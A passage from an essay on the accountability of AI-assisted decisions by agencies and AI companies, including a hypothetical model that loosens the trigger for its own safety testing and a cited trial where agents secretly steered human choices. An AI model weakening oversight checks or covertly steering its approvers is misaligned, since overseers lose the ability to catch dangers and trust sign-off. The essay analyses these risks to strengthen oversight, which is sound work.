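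No duties apply to the fee reminder if it only repeats a bill the agency has already sent. If it adds a penalty or states a new amount, it becomes a demand under clause 1, whether or not an official meant to make one. The letter to Joseph Pintarich would count as a decision for the same reason.

The regulation needs the duties in a different form, because a rule has no single recipient who can ask for a review. Public comment takes the place of review on request, and the officials' reasons must cover the choices that the model made while drafting. Some of these look purely technical. Suppose the amended rule would cost $100 million now and prevent $150 million of harm in ten years. To compare the two, officials reduce the later sum by a yearly discount rate:

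150 ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ 112

150 ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ 76

At a 3% discount rate, the benefit is worth $112 million today and exceeds the cost, but at 7% it is worth $76 million and does not. If the rate came from the model, the model's output may in effect have determined the policy. Caputo suggests that AI tools could state such assumptions for legislators and show how the conclusion changes under different ones. An agency that starts from an AI draft should have to publish that comparison.

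He also recommends checking the evidence a model cites against the official record. Revisions need similar care, because American law requires a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal the public commented on. An agency that asked a model to rewrite the rule in response to comments could easily produce a text that nobody had foreseen, and would then have to invite comments again.

### When a model decides when to test models

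AI developers run safety evaluations to check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people who oversee it. A full round is slow and expensive, so a developer needs a rule for when to run one. Suppose a company runs a round each time its newest model gains 10 points on an internal capability scale. It asks a model to review this policy, and the model raises the trigger to 20 points. If capability rises by five points a month, the time between rounds will grow from two months to four, saving three rounds a year. A dangerous ability would go unnoticed for two months on average instead of one.

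No public report describes a company doing exactly this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that people still control the consequential go/no-go decisions at leading developers. But it also cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task while people supervise and approve the results.

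The choice of a testing trigger could easily pass to a model unnoticed because it looks like a technical setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework as making the chief executive or "a person designated by them" responsible for decisions to deploy a model. A company could follow such a rule and still let a model choose the trigger, which determines what evidence the chief executive has. According to the same evaluation, OpenAI could be clearer about when it revisits its decisions. Clause 7 is meant to fill that gap.

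*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), a short workshop paper, discusses almost the same case. It argues that legislatures have long had a similar problem, because they give power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Someone who delegates to an AI system may likewise be unable to check its work or tell whether it is pursuing the intended goal.

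He borrows several devices from administrative law, starting with limited delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must explicitly say when it is delegating a question of major importance. Similarly, an AI system should have a defined task, and some tasks might stay with people. He would also require AI systems to give reasons for their decisions, as agencies must, and to consider comments from the people affected.

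On this view, a company could let a model do the research and propose a testing trigger if it gave the model clear guidance, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. Caputo would take a similar approach to assigning staff to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The model would explain its allocation, and a person would approve very large changes.

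Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that people may need to design "critical risk thresholds" themselves or closely supervise the AI systems that do. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that a risk threshold sets how much danger is acceptable, while an evaluation threshold only sets when to test for it. That distinction is weak in practice, because a company that tests too rarely will not know that a model has crossed the risk threshold.

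The borrowed devices also have weaknesses. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935, so a company that copied this standard would have a very loose one. The company could write a stricter principle, such as "no model may gain more than 10 points without a full round of tests", but then a person would practically have set the trigger, leaving the model little to decide.

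Reasons are also less dependable than Caputo hoped. He thought that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning might eventually give a better guarantee than human officials can. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a later paper he co-led, describes these techniques as often unreliable.

Caputo calls the paper's analysis preliminary, says that much of administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance, and leaves actual rules for delegation to later work. The seven clauses are one attempt at such rules. They are stricter than his proposal because they require a second reviewer for a Level 3 decision, as well as a person who signs it.

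Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers publish a list of decisions no AI may make and report how many planted errors the human approvers catch, to check that human sign-off is real. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. That figure can overstate the agent's influence, since some people might have chosen the same option anyway, but it is a good reason to run the planted-error test. Anthropic has said it may require human approval of "certain decisions" in AI research, without saying which.

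For testing triggers, a company could reduce the burden by letting the model tighten the trigger alone and requiring two people to approve any loosening. Tightening the trigger by mistake wastes some money, but loosening it by mistake may hide a danger. If the model proposed one loosening a month and each person spent two days reviewing it, the reviews would take 48 working days a year, which is very little for a large AI company.

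### A company with no court behind it

If an agency loosened a safety rule in this way, someone affected could sue. A court could demand the full record, reject post hoc rationalisations and cancel the rule. Caputo's 2025 paper does not suggest who would do this for a private company.

Kolt and colleagues point out that the law uses reason-giving to govern not only government but also corporations and trustees, whom outsiders cannot watch in real time. But shareholders and trust beneficiaries can often sue if the people in charge breach their duties, while people whom an untested model might harm generally have no such claim until the harm happens.

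Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, is an example of what a company can build instead. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report explaining whether, and why, it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, and staff can report breaches anonymously to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside party checks, roughly as a reviewing court would, whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

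The difference from a court matters most when an outsider disagrees with the company, because outside reviewers of a risk report can publish their criticism but cannot block a release. The policy requires a full outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

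The board can also change the policy after consulting that trust, without inviting public comment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In the current version, the company no longer promises to meet every recommended safeguard regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be right, but an American agency would normally have to publish its argument and answer objections before dropping a binding rule.

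Outside law fills part of the gap. According to GovAI, company frameworks like this one became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks require developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. But releasing a model is different from triggering a test, and Pistillo and colleagues find that existing laws largely do not require companies to disclose which internal decisions they have handed to AI. Voluntary access also has limits. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, the published version withheld most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the study.

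Only some of the courts' tools transfer to companies. Without a judge, a company can still keep a record, state its true reasons, reserve certain decisions for people and test whether those people catch planted errors. But its leaders can also drop these duties, and they will be most tempted to when a rival is about to release a better model. A statute could address this by letting a regulator demand the record behind any decision to loosen the conditions that trigger testing, and suspend the change until it had examined the reasons. The regulator would need staff who understand the tests, and companies would lose some speed and secrecy.

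Courts don't guarantee a lasting remedy either, as the return of the Arkansas care formula showed. Employees of an AI company also know far more about its models than a judge would, so they may internally report problems that a lawsuit would miss. The strongest arrangement would probably let employees take concerns to a regulator with the power to act on them.

### A reminder that never arrives

The fee reminder seems the easiest of the five cases, but the test fails if the case is changed slightly. Suppose a city sends 200,000 bills a year and charges $40 for late payment. It cannot afford to phone everybody, so it uses a model to predict which 50,000 people are most likely to forget.

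The test gives the other 150,000 no protection. Not calling them is not a decision under clause 1, because the city has not refused them anything. The late fee is a decision, but no AI output influenced it, since the billing system adds the fee on a fixed date. If the model underestimates how often people who have just moved house miss bills, they will pay more late fees and nobody will have to investigate.

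An audit could find the problem cheaply. The city would phone 2,000 of the skipped people, chosen at random, and compare their late payment rate with that of the rest. Suppose 2% of those it phones pay late, against 4% of those it does not. The calls would save an average of 80 cents per person, and each call costs $2, so the city is right not to phone everyone. But if the calls cut late payment by 10 percentage points among people who had recently moved, each call to them would save $4, and the model should have been picking them.

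To require this audit, clause 1 would have to cover withholding help that the agency gives to others in a similar position. That would also trigger the other duties, including the Level 1 notice. A letter telling someone that a model had decided not to remind her about her bill would itself be a reminder, so the new wording should trigger only the audit.

Even so, the change would cover many harmless uses. Agencies choose whom to help whenever they target a leaflet, a training course or an invitation to a flu clinic. If a large agency had 300 such lists and spent four hours classifying each, the work would take one person about eight months. Some managers would avoid it by contacting nobody, which could leave more people worse off than the model did. The burden seems reasonable where the person left out might miss a cancer screening or a school place, but probably not where only a $40 fee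 is at stake. A legislature could limit the change to Levels 2 and 3, which would spare agencies most of the paperwork but leave the city's late fees uncorrected.
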